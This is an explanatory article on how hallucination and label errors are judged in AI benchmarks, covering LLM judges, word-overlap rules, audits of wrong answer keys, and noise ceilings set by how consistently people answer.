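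Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, which makes it the better judge if the target is factual correctness. But the faithfulness prompt set a different criterion, and GPT-5.4 may have followed it more literally, since Mistral's answers were long and a short reference supports little of a long answer. Claude seems to have accepted many true additions despite the instruction, which might worry an evaluator who wanted faithfulness labels. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their data cannot show which judge was more accurate by that criterion.

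The correctness prompt also has a drawback: the judge can catch a false detail that the reference doesn't mention only if it knows the detail is false. A strict faithfulness rule flags every added detail, true or false. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's misses rose from 2 to 24, and Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. All seven judges had handled six simple test cases correctly under this prompt, so a small model can apparently follow the rule in simple cases and still fail to apply it to real answers.

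### Was it the criterion?

The correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge, which might have improved agreement with the annotator by itself. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a long, structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. Kappa was 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (long) for the faithfulness prompts, and 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (long) for the correctness prompts. Because the added structure made little difference to the correctness prompt and lowered the faithfulness prompt's agreement with the annotator, the criterion explains the gain, at least for GPT-5-mini, the only judge in this test.

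A further experiment tested whether added detail caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer, without changing or adding a word. People checked the results and discarded two. The deletions shortened the remaining 138 answers from an average of 48 words to 16.

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). For example, one question asked which city the River Yarra flows through, and the model answered Melbourne, adding that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. GPT-5-mini flagged this answer, but not the version without the added detail. Added detail therefore caused many of the false alarms, but not all, because 28 answers were flagged both before and after they were shortened.

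Some of the "false alarms" may also have been justified. Asked about the colours of ancient statues, a model correctly said that the Greeks and Romans painted them, then described a technique called "flesh-toning". The model may well have invented the name, but both annotators passed the answer. Long answers contain more claims to check. The three judges that agreed best with the first annotator under the correctness prompt disagreed with that annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones. The second annotator also agreed with the first somewhat less often on answers that had been cut off. It is hard to tell how much of the extra disagreement comes from the judges and how much from the human labels.

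The researchers limited the length of the models' output, so 258 of the 900 answers stop mid-text, including about two-thirds of the answers to TruthfulQA's questions. The main results also rest on one annotator's labels, English questions with short references, and answers from three small models that were already old in 2026. The exact kappas could be quite different for newer models. The central finding is more likely to hold, because it follows from the two definitions whenever models add true details.

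### Rules that compare words

Evaluators also use rules that need no LLM judge and take less computation. A common one is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts have in common in the same order, not necessarily side by side. The score is usually the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of the answer's words that are in this series and the fraction of the reference's words that are. The answer about the Yarra has 19 words and has one, "Melbourne", in common with its one-word reference. The fractions are 1/19 and 1, so the score is 0.10.

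A false answer can score much higher. One reference in the study is "The Taliban was behind the murder attempt on Malala Yousafzai". An answer that repeated this sentence but replaced "Taliban" with the wrong one-word name would match nine of the ten words and score 0.90.

To turn the score into a label, an evaluator picks a cut-off and calls every answer below it a hallucination. Published tests of detectors have used 0.3 and 0.5, and the Melbourne answer fails at both. Valjakka and colleagues instead looked for the cut-offs that agreed best with their human annotator, which were only 0.03 to 0.07. At that level, sharing a word or two with the reference is often enough to pass. When they chose the cut-off using one part of the answers and tested it on the rest, it missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 63 of the 499 sound answers. Higher cut-offs would catch more hallucinations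 but would also flag more long correct answers.

Entailment rules err in the other direction. They use a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and label an answer a hallucination if it does not follow from the reference, which is close to applying the faithfulness formula literally. The version that Valjakka and colleagues tested missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinations but flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers. This is unsurprising with such short references, since the word "Melbourne" alone implies nothing about a river.

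The simplest rule accepts only answers that are identical to the reference. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the correct answers this rule misses, using riddles that native speakers of 51 languages wrote about their own cultures. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the riddle means 9 November, and the reference answer is "Schicksalstag", or "day of fate". A model that answered "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate") was right, but its answer did not match the reference exactly.

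Nguyen and colleagues collected 170,520 responses from 28 model configurations. They accepted exact matches automatically, ignoring capitalization. Native speakers graded the most frequent of the other answers, and two LLM judges graded most of the rest, with their grade counting only if they agreed. Exact matching missed about 47% of the answers that this process judged correct. Reviewing the answers that didn't match generally raised the scores of weaker models by a larger proportion, and it moved Claude Opus 4.7, in a version that reasons before answering, from fifth place to third.

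The LLM judges also had trouble with answers that native speakers had labelled as valid but different from the reference. Each judge rejected 25–29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers labelled simply as correct. A judge given a reference answer seems to rely on it even when its instructions allow alternatives.

In *CulturalRiddles*, people also disagreed about the word "hallucinated". When two native speakers graded the same answers, their kappa was 0.80 for correctness but only 0.31 for which of 13 types each answer was. The "hallucinated" type covered answers that were made up or completely irrelevant, while another type covered answers that named the wrong thing in the right category. For the German riddle, an annotator labelled "the Reichstag fire" (1933) as hallucinated and "11 September 2001" as the wrong thing in the right category. Both are real events, and another careful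 annotator could easily have given them the same label. Nguyen and colleagues use the types only descriptively, which seems wise.

### When the source is the standard

Faithfulness is the right criterion when the user wants to know what a particular text contains. If someone asks for a summary of a medical report and the model adds a true fact about the disease, the reader may think the doctor wrote it. The same applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model has to answer from documents found by a search. The source in these tasks is supposed to be complete, whereas the reference answer "Melbourne" isn't meant to be a full account of the city. Valjakka and colleagues therefore limit their criticism to benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness.

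Labelling is hard even with a full source document. *FaithBench* (2024) is a set of summaries by ten language models in which people marked hallucinations. It has one label for consistent summaries and another for "unwanted" hallucinations, which contradict the source or lack support. Two more labels cover a grey area. "Benign" hallucinations are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, much like "Rome, since 1871", and "questionable" ones are hard to classify. Agreement between annotators on these two labels was low.

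Automatic detectors were right only about 50% of the time on FaithBench. This is weak evidence of their accuracy on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench's articles were chosen from those on which detectors often disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and on inconsistent summaries.

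An evaluator who needs a yes-or-no label still has to decide whether the benign cases count as hallucinations. If they do, the label measures faithfulness to the source; otherwise, it comes close to measuring factual correctness.

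## What wrong labels do to scores, and how they are found

Labels can be wrong even when the evaluator has a clear criterion for them. On a wrongly labelled question, a model loses a point if it answers correctly and gains one if it makes the same mistake as the label. Even a few wrong labels can put models in the wrong order if some models share the mistakes and others don't.

### When errors are independent

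Suppose a benchmark asks yes-or-no questions. Let a be a model's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the model errs equally often whether or not the label is wrong. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the questions. It also matches when both are wrong, on (1 − a)e of them, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore

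observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. In general, if e is the share of wrong labels and a is the true accuracy, the score is e + (1 − 2e)a, so each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2e points. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 95% score 86% and 90.5% if 5% of labels are wrong, and 74% and 77% if 20% are wrong. The better model still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but its lead shrinks and becomes harder to distinguish from chance. An evaluator who knows e can recover the true accuracy, since a = (observed score − e) / (1 − 2e).

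When a question has many possible answers, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the second term is close to zero and the score is close to a(1 − e).

### When the model repeats the key's mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because models can share the misconceptions of the people who write answer keys. Suppose again that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 95%. A second model is actually right on 93% of the questions and gives the key's wrong answer wherever the key is wrong. It scores 93% + 5% = 98%, three points more than the perfect model, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the ranking is wrong.

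Land and Bikel (2026) found a milder case in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which used the answers of 114 models to look for label errors in seven benchmarks. Six of the models were reward models, which developers train to score answers by how much people would like them. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as probably wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that difference would give Skywork a two-point advantage over its peers.

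Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. They may also have tuned it, perhaps indirectly, to do well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

### Where the bad keys collect

Researchers often drop questions that every model gets right, since these do nothing to separate the models. Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 reference answers are wrong and that every model matches the key on 500 questions. If no model repeats the key's mistakes, all 30 bad questions are among the other 500. Dropping the solved ones doubles the error rate, from 3% to 6%, without adding a single error. (Google's last step in rebuilding SimpleQA, which removed 73 easy questions, pushes in the same direction.)

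Medical benchmarks show this concentration. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four of them. All twelve matched the key on 1,448 questions and all twelve missed 107. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed some of the reference answers and took a second look at those it had faulted:

| Questions | Number reviewed | Reference answers faulted | Of these, simply wrong |
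|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models matched the key | 60 (a sample) | 0 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 4 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) | 18 |

Most of the other faulted questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. One was whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate on its own to judge outcomes after a stroke. All twelve models answered "no", but the reference answer is "yes".

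Questions that every model misses lower all scores equally, so they cannot change the ranking. The middle row matters more when models' scores are close, but removing all 125 faulted questions did not change the order of the twelve models.

The zero in the first row doesn't rule out bad reference answers among the 1,448 solved questions. If 5% of them (about 70) had bad reference answers, a random sample of 60 would contain none of these about one time in twenty. If the sample did contain one, Claude would have to notice a mistake that twelve other models had made.

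Errors can be much more common in a hard benchmark. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which companies widely use to test their best models. With the help of outside experts, they accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revisions corrected worked solutions and unclear wording as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but models had helped to check answers and suggest repairs, so the new key may lean towards answers that models tend to give.

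### Checking only the disputed labels

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors usually rely on models to select which ones to check. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source text. They had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 label 160 items from each dataset under four differently worded prompts, then averaged the models' probabilities. When the result differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors relabelled the item without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements.

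| Dataset | Text to check | Labels the models disputed | Label errors found | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims based on Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Some labelling errors are obvious. BEGIN originally labelled the text "She is the nominee in 2016" as "inconsistent" with a source text that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

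These percentages imply that the models disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels and that the authors overturned about 84 of those. The original label was therefore right in more than half of the disagreements. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were human errors.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues compared. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth. Among the items with corrected labels, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 classified only 36% as consistent. It had apparently learned from its training labels to classify too many texts as inconsistent, which raised its score on the uncorrected test labels. The 98% model in the arithmetic above is a more extreme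 example of the same effect.

The authors rechecked only items on which the models' answers differed from the label, so they would have missed any mistake the models shared with the original annotators. The corrections could also only raise the combined models' score, because with two possible labels, every label the authors changed made a mismatch into a match. The score rose from about 72% to 85%.

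If 5% of the 458 undisputed labels (about 23) were also wrong, the datasets' overall error rate would be 16.7% rather than 13.1%, and the combined models' true accuracy would be 81% rather than 85%. The error rates in the table are therefore best read as minimums, and the models' corrected scores as somewhat too high. Models outside the pair, such as Llama 3, also scored higher after the correction, but this is only partly reassuring because language models share many errors. A better test would have people check a random sample of undisputed items mixed in with the disputed ones.

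*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a language model for Arabic, describes a larger audit with the same limitation. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark questions (5.3%), with rates ranging from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one. Three leading models reviewed only the questions that at least one strong baseline model had missed. Removing such a question raises the score of any model that missed it, whether or not the reference answer was wrong, so even a mistaken removal looks like an improvement.

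### When the models agree and the key is right

Replacing a test's answer key with the answer most models chose can introduce more errors than it fixes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question if at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 flagged questions against authoritative sources on the web. It found the key right in 65.4% of cases and the models' answer right in 23.8%. In the rest, both answers were wrong or the sources did not settle the matter.

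Land and Bikel use a more selective signal, namely which models disagree with the key. Stronger models should match a correct reference answer more often than weaker ones do, and a wrong one less often. To measure this, they borrow item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and describes each question by a curve:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

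Here b is the question's difficulty, k is how sharply the question separates weak from strong models, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. The researchers fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fitted better, meaning that matching the key became less likely as ability rose, they listed the question as possibly mislabelled.

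The list had 874 of the 20,986 questions. A checker based on GPT-5.4 judged 81% of those 874 to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the questions not on the list. It judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did almost as well, at 91.5% for the top 200.

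The method cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a good trick question. If weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, the curve also slopes downwards. Land and Bikel's checker may well accept the same wrong answer, since it is GPT-5.4 weighing the judgements of several strong models. Their list is best used to decide which questions a person should read first, as they recommend.

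Reading the flagged questions by hand showed where many errors came from. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule. In RM-Bench, for example, researchers inserted mistakes into one answer and labelled the other as better. But in the hardest version, the "better" answer was deliberately brief and the flawed one was detailed, so a reader could reasonably prefer the flawed one. The method flagged 32% of the questions in that part of RM-Bench, compared with less than 1% of those in GSM-MC, a set of school mathematics problems. Other errors were copied from older datasets, whose labels benchmark designers rarely recheck. A third group of questions had no single best answer.

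### Why annotators miss false claims

Many label errors come from people overlooking evidence they had. Nahum and colleagues also hired workers on Mechanical Turk, three for each of 400 items. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.07). Even when all three called a text consistent with its source, the label was "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time, both originally and after the recheck. A contradiction can be one wrong word in a paragraph, which a person reading quickly will probably miss. The two authors missed contradictions too. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had spotted something the other hadn't.

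An answer's tone makes such mistakes more likely. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and another to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

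The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels are imperfect, since the researchers knew what they were looking for. But to explain the reversal, a cautious tone would have to make them find fewer errors, the opposite of its effect on the crowd workers.

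Annotators' other impressions of an answer can also affect their marks for factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. The instructions defined factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should have lowered the marks for relevance but not for accuracy. Annotators lowered both. When a separate group rated answers for overall quality, factual errors lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer did, and ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68.

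Labellers share these errors, so a majority vote does not remove them, and they favour particular models. If people label the test answers, a developer can raise a model's score by making it sound more confident.

### Automated checkers against annotators

A program can look up every claim without getting tired. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) works much like FActScore but searches the web for evidence on each claim. SAFE's developers reported that it sometimes did better than non-expert annotators, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025).

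Such a comparison needs a standard that is independent of both sides. Findeis and colleagues made one by planting errors in answers written by GPT-4o mini. The model wrote two long answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers changed one to three facts, such as a name, date or number, in one of the answers. They corrected any obvious mistakes in the other answer and treated it as the right choice. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other gives it eight.

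Three human annotators chose the right answer 76.8% of the time when they made a choice, but they called 18% of the pairs a tie. If a tie counts as half right, their score is about 72%. GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time when the prompt only asked for the better answer. This rose to 81% with a version of SAFE to check the facts.

The gain from searching is less clear than it looks from these numbers. With a longer prompt, which among other things told it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without any search, and adding the fact-checker raised that only to 80%. The planted errors were also the kind that a search finds easily. The experiment is fair evidence that ordinary annotators miss wrong dates and names in long texts, and that a careful automated check can match or beat them at finding such errors. It provides little evidence about claims for which information on the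 web is misleading or missing.

The same researchers tested judges on pairs of programming solutions, one a correct solution from an existing dataset and the other a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges, all OpenAI models, chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. This may be because they favoured code in the style of their own. Letting them run the code raised the figure to about 70%. Automated checkers seem most useful when they bring in evidence that the model does not already have.

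### Errors in programs that make the key

Some answer keys come from a program that applies written rules to each case. This avoids the errors of tired annotators but can repeat one bug many times. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules, such as tax rules and company policies. In RuleArena, a tax benchmark, one line of a form tells the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program left out the second step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 instead of the correct tax bill of $703, so a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between two models.

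Comparing a program's final answers with known results does not catch every bug. In another tax case, a program had to count two $2,000 exemptions, one for a taxpayer, Alice, and one for her father, Bob. It counted Bob twice and Alice not at all, so the total was still the correct $4,000.

Errors in the scoring program can distort scores more than errors in the answer key. In a tax test from the LegalBench collection, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with no change to the models' answers or the key.

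An auditor can find some labelling errors without knowing the right answers. In PolicyGuardBench, a model must judge from a summary whether an AI agent's actions break a given policy. Xiao and Cai searched it for items with identical text but different labels, and found 60 such groups among the 11,545 items of one test set. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. The search takes little effort and needs no judge, but it cannot show which of the conflicting labels is wrong, and it misses every error in an item that has no duplicate.

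### When auditors disagree

The labels an audit produces can be as doubtful as the ones they replace. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick judged the same pairs of replies, any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of them, and all three judged only 38 of the 191 to be errors. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

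A better source can settle such a dispute when the label is a date or a tax bill, but not when it is a preference. Some of the disputed labels may rank a confident false reply above a cautious true one, as Hosking and colleagues' results would suggest. Those labels are errors if the target is factual correctness. But where neither reply contains a false claim, a judge that "corrects" the label may only be recording a different preference.

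## How consistent people are, and what ceiling that sets

An auditor cannot check a label that records a preference or an opinion against a document, but can ask the same person again. People often give a different answer the second time. No model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat, so researchers measure people's consistency to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach.

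### Asking the same people twice

Test-retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again later. Lasting differences between people don't lower it, as they do inter-annotator agreement. Two people who always give opposite answers to a question about gun control have perfect test-retest agreement but never agree with each other. The length of the wait affects the result, because people asked again the next day may remember their first answer, and people asked a year later may have changed their minds.

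In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took part in experiments and filled in questionnaires, including questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. When they answered the GSS questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

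The researchers then gave a language model information about each participant and had it answer the GSS questions as that person. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, the model is Claude Opus 5.5. They also fine-tuned (trained further) a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, questionnaires and GSS answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first:

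| Source of the prediction | Match with the person's answers | As a share of 79.5% | Share of the gap between baseline and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
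| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is the modal-response baseline, which predicts the most common answer for everyone. A simulation given people's demographics, such as age, gender and race, beat it by only 1.1 points.

The interviews helped a lot more, even though the researchers had removed questions that duplicated those in the test. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview was redundant, since deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, so the simulation relied mainly on the interview's content and very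 little on its wording.

### What "92% as accurate" leaves out

The best prompted simulation matched people's answers 72.8% of the time, which is 92% of the rate at which people matched themselves. That sounds close to perfect, but the modal-response baseline already gets 75% on the same scale without any information about the individual. A more informative measure starts from the baseline:

share of the gap = (model's match − baseline) / (test-retest agreement − baseline)

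This gives (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%. The formula works like Cohen's kappa, with the baseline in place of chance agreement and test-retest agreement in place of 100%.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, became known for the simpler kind of ratio. It reported that simulations based on interviews reproduced participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. Participants matched their own earlier answers about 80% of the time, so the simulations matched about 68% of the answers, not 85%. The closest equivalent in the 2026 version is the interview-only simulation, at 87%, so a newer model changed the result little. Most of the rise to 92% came from adding the survey answers. The 2026 abstract gives the raw percentages next to the retest figure, which makes them harder to misread, but readers still need the baseline to see how much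 the simulation captured about individuals.

Consistency also differs between groups, which a single retest figure doesn't show. Park and colleagues found that their best prompted simulation was 5.2 points more accurate for the political ideology it predicted best than for the one it predicted worst. The participants' own consistency also varied by 5.2 points across ideologies. An evaluator who divided every group's score by the same 79.5% could therefore blame the model for inconsistency in the people. When the simulation was given only demographics, the gap was 7.9 points, more than the differences in people's consistency would explain.

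### Why agreement between people is not the limit

A good model can score above 79.5%, because a person's second answer is a noisy predictor of their first.

Suppose two annotators label yes-or-no items, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so a typical annotator scores 68% when judged against another. A model that is always right would agree with each annotator on 80% of items. A model whose errors are independent of theirs will score above 68% against either annotator if it is right more than 80% of the time.

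Shared errors have the opposite effect. If both annotators give the same wrong answers on 20% of items and are right on the rest, they agree on everything, but a perfect model agrees with each of them on only 80%. So agreement between people can be lower or higher than a perfect model's score.

When one person answers the same question twice, simple arithmetic puts limits on the ceiling. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the person gives each possible answer, and suppose that these stay the same and that the two answers are independent. Then

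test-retest agreement = p₁² + p₂² + …

best possible match = the largest of p₁, p₂, …

A model gets the best possible match by always predicting the person's most likely answer, so its match rate equals the probability of that answer. This rate is at least the test-retest agreement, because that agreement is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is an average of the probabilities weighted by themselves and so can't exceed the largest one. The rate is at most the square root of the test-retest agreement, because the square of the largest probability is one of the terms in the sum. Both limits also hold for averages over many people and questions.

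For the GSS, the ceiling would then be somewhere between 79.5% and 89.2%, the square root of 0.795. It would be at the bottom of this range if people were certain of most answers and picked completely at random on the rest, and near the top if they wavered slightly on every question. With a ceiling of 89.2%, the best prompted simulation would have covered only 45% of the gap from the baseline, compared with 67% if the ceiling is 79.5%. (People who remembered their first answers would make the retest figure too high, and people who really changed their minds would make it too low.)

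Many researchers have treated agreement between people as a hard limit on machine performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in widely cited papers and university lectures, although a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen had already listed 20 systems that exceeded the supposed limit. Richie and colleagues tested the claim in a simulation. Each item had a single number x, and each of two simulated annotators labelled it "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so their labels were nearly certain for extreme values of x and close to a coin toss when x was near zero. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels.

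On 100 new items, averaged over 100 runs, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. The model did better because it had learned which label was more likely for a given x and always chose that one, whereas the annotators sometimes chose the less likely label. Richie and colleagues point out that the two annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the items twice. The result therefore also applies to test-retest agreement.

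They then made the setting more realistic, with annotators who had different thresholds for "yes", labelled more consistently, or used information the model lacked. The model's score was still higher than the annotators' agreement under a broad range of conditions, but it was lower when the model lacked too much of the annotators' information. Human agreement does help to predict a model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two across the runs of the simple version.

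Mistaking human agreement for a ceiling on models' scores can waste money on new labels. The labels for SimLex-999, a dataset of word similarity, were collected partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on older datasets. If Richie and colleagues are right, those datasets could still have been used to tell which models were better.

Real models also outscore people on some benchmarks. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 models on 16 tasks designed for embedding models. People averaged 77.6% and the best model 80.1%. The study scored people against each dataset's existing labels, so a low human score can mean that the task is hard or that the labels are odd. When people named the emotion in a text, they matched the label only 45.8% of the time and agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.39). When two annotators sorted scientific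 papers into groups, they agreed no better than chance.

El Assadi and colleagues suspect that a "superhuman" score on such tasks often means that a model has learned a dataset's quirks. That is plausible, and it fits the GoEmotions model that matched the consensus labels better than most of the annotators did. But Richie and colleagues' simulation shows that a model can also beat human agreement legitimately, by filtering out noise. We can't tell from the scores alone which has happened. The human figures in *HUME* are also rough, because they come from one or two annotators per task and at most about 50 items.

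### Ceilings for average ratings

Researchers often want to predict a group's average rating rather than one person's answer. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the ceiling depends on how many people took part. To estimate the ceiling without asking anyone twice, researchers randomly divide the participants into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings, a measure called split-half reliability.

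Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, did this for ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. Their models process images, but the method is the same for text. They split 25 participants into groups of 12 and 13, repeated this 20 times and found an average correlation of 0.50. This is too low as an estimate for all 25, because each half has only half the people. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

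reliability of the full group = 2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

A reliability of 0.67 means that two-thirds of the variance in the average ratings comes from real differences between the images, as the group sees them, and one-third is noise. If a second group of 25 people rated the same images, its averages would correlate at about 0.67 with the first group's. A perfect model's predictions could reach a correlation of √0.67, or 0.82, with the first group's averages, because only the averages would contain noise.

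Models can be noisy too. When Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained one of their best models from different random starting points, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with each other. Spearman's correction for unreliability takes both sources of noise into account:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human data × reliability of the model)

This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the human averages. Dividing by √(0.67 × 0.91) = 0.78 gives a corrected correlation of 0.79. This estimates how well the model would do if neither its predictions nor the human averages had any noise, which helps in judging whether the model has picked up on what people respond to. Someone who trains the model once and uses it still gets a correlation of 0.62.

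The correction raises a model's score more when its predictions are less consistent, because lower reliability makes the denominator smaller. Two other models in the study, ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3, had observed correlations of 0.51 and 0.50. After the correction, EfficientNetB3 is slightly ahead, at 0.67 to ResNet152's 0.65, because its predictions varied more between training runs.

The ceiling also depends on the dataset. By the general Spearman-Brown formula, having 100 participants instead of 25 would raise the reliability of the ratings to 0.89 and a perfect model's correlation with them to 0.94. A model that has reached the ceiling with 25 participants may therefore have room to improve with 100.

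Spearman's correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and it can give impossible results if they are not. The same participants had also rated the images' quality, with a reliability of 0.76, and average quality correlated with average authenticity at 0.84. The corrected correlation is 0.84 / √(0.76 × 0.67) = 1.18, but no correlation can exceed 1. This probably happened because participants who happened to like an image rated it higher on both scales. An evaluator could have the same problem when predicting people's answers from other answers those people gave on the same day.

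Split-half reliability treats lasting disagreements between people as noise. If half of the participants always find an image authentic and the other half never do, their test-retest agreement is perfect, but the average rating in each half of the split still depends on who is assigned to it. Treating these disagreements as noise is reasonable if the target is the average rating, but it makes split-half reliability a poor guide to how well a model could predict one person.

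Comparing people with each other can also show where a model's behaviour differs from theirs even when its accuracy doesn't. In *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people per task judged whether successive images matched in category, identity or position. The best models' consistency with people was 64% of the consistency between two halves of the participants. One of the general-purpose models that handle images and text was more accurate than people, but these models reproduced people's pattern of right and wrong answers less well than most of the small models trained on the tasks' images.

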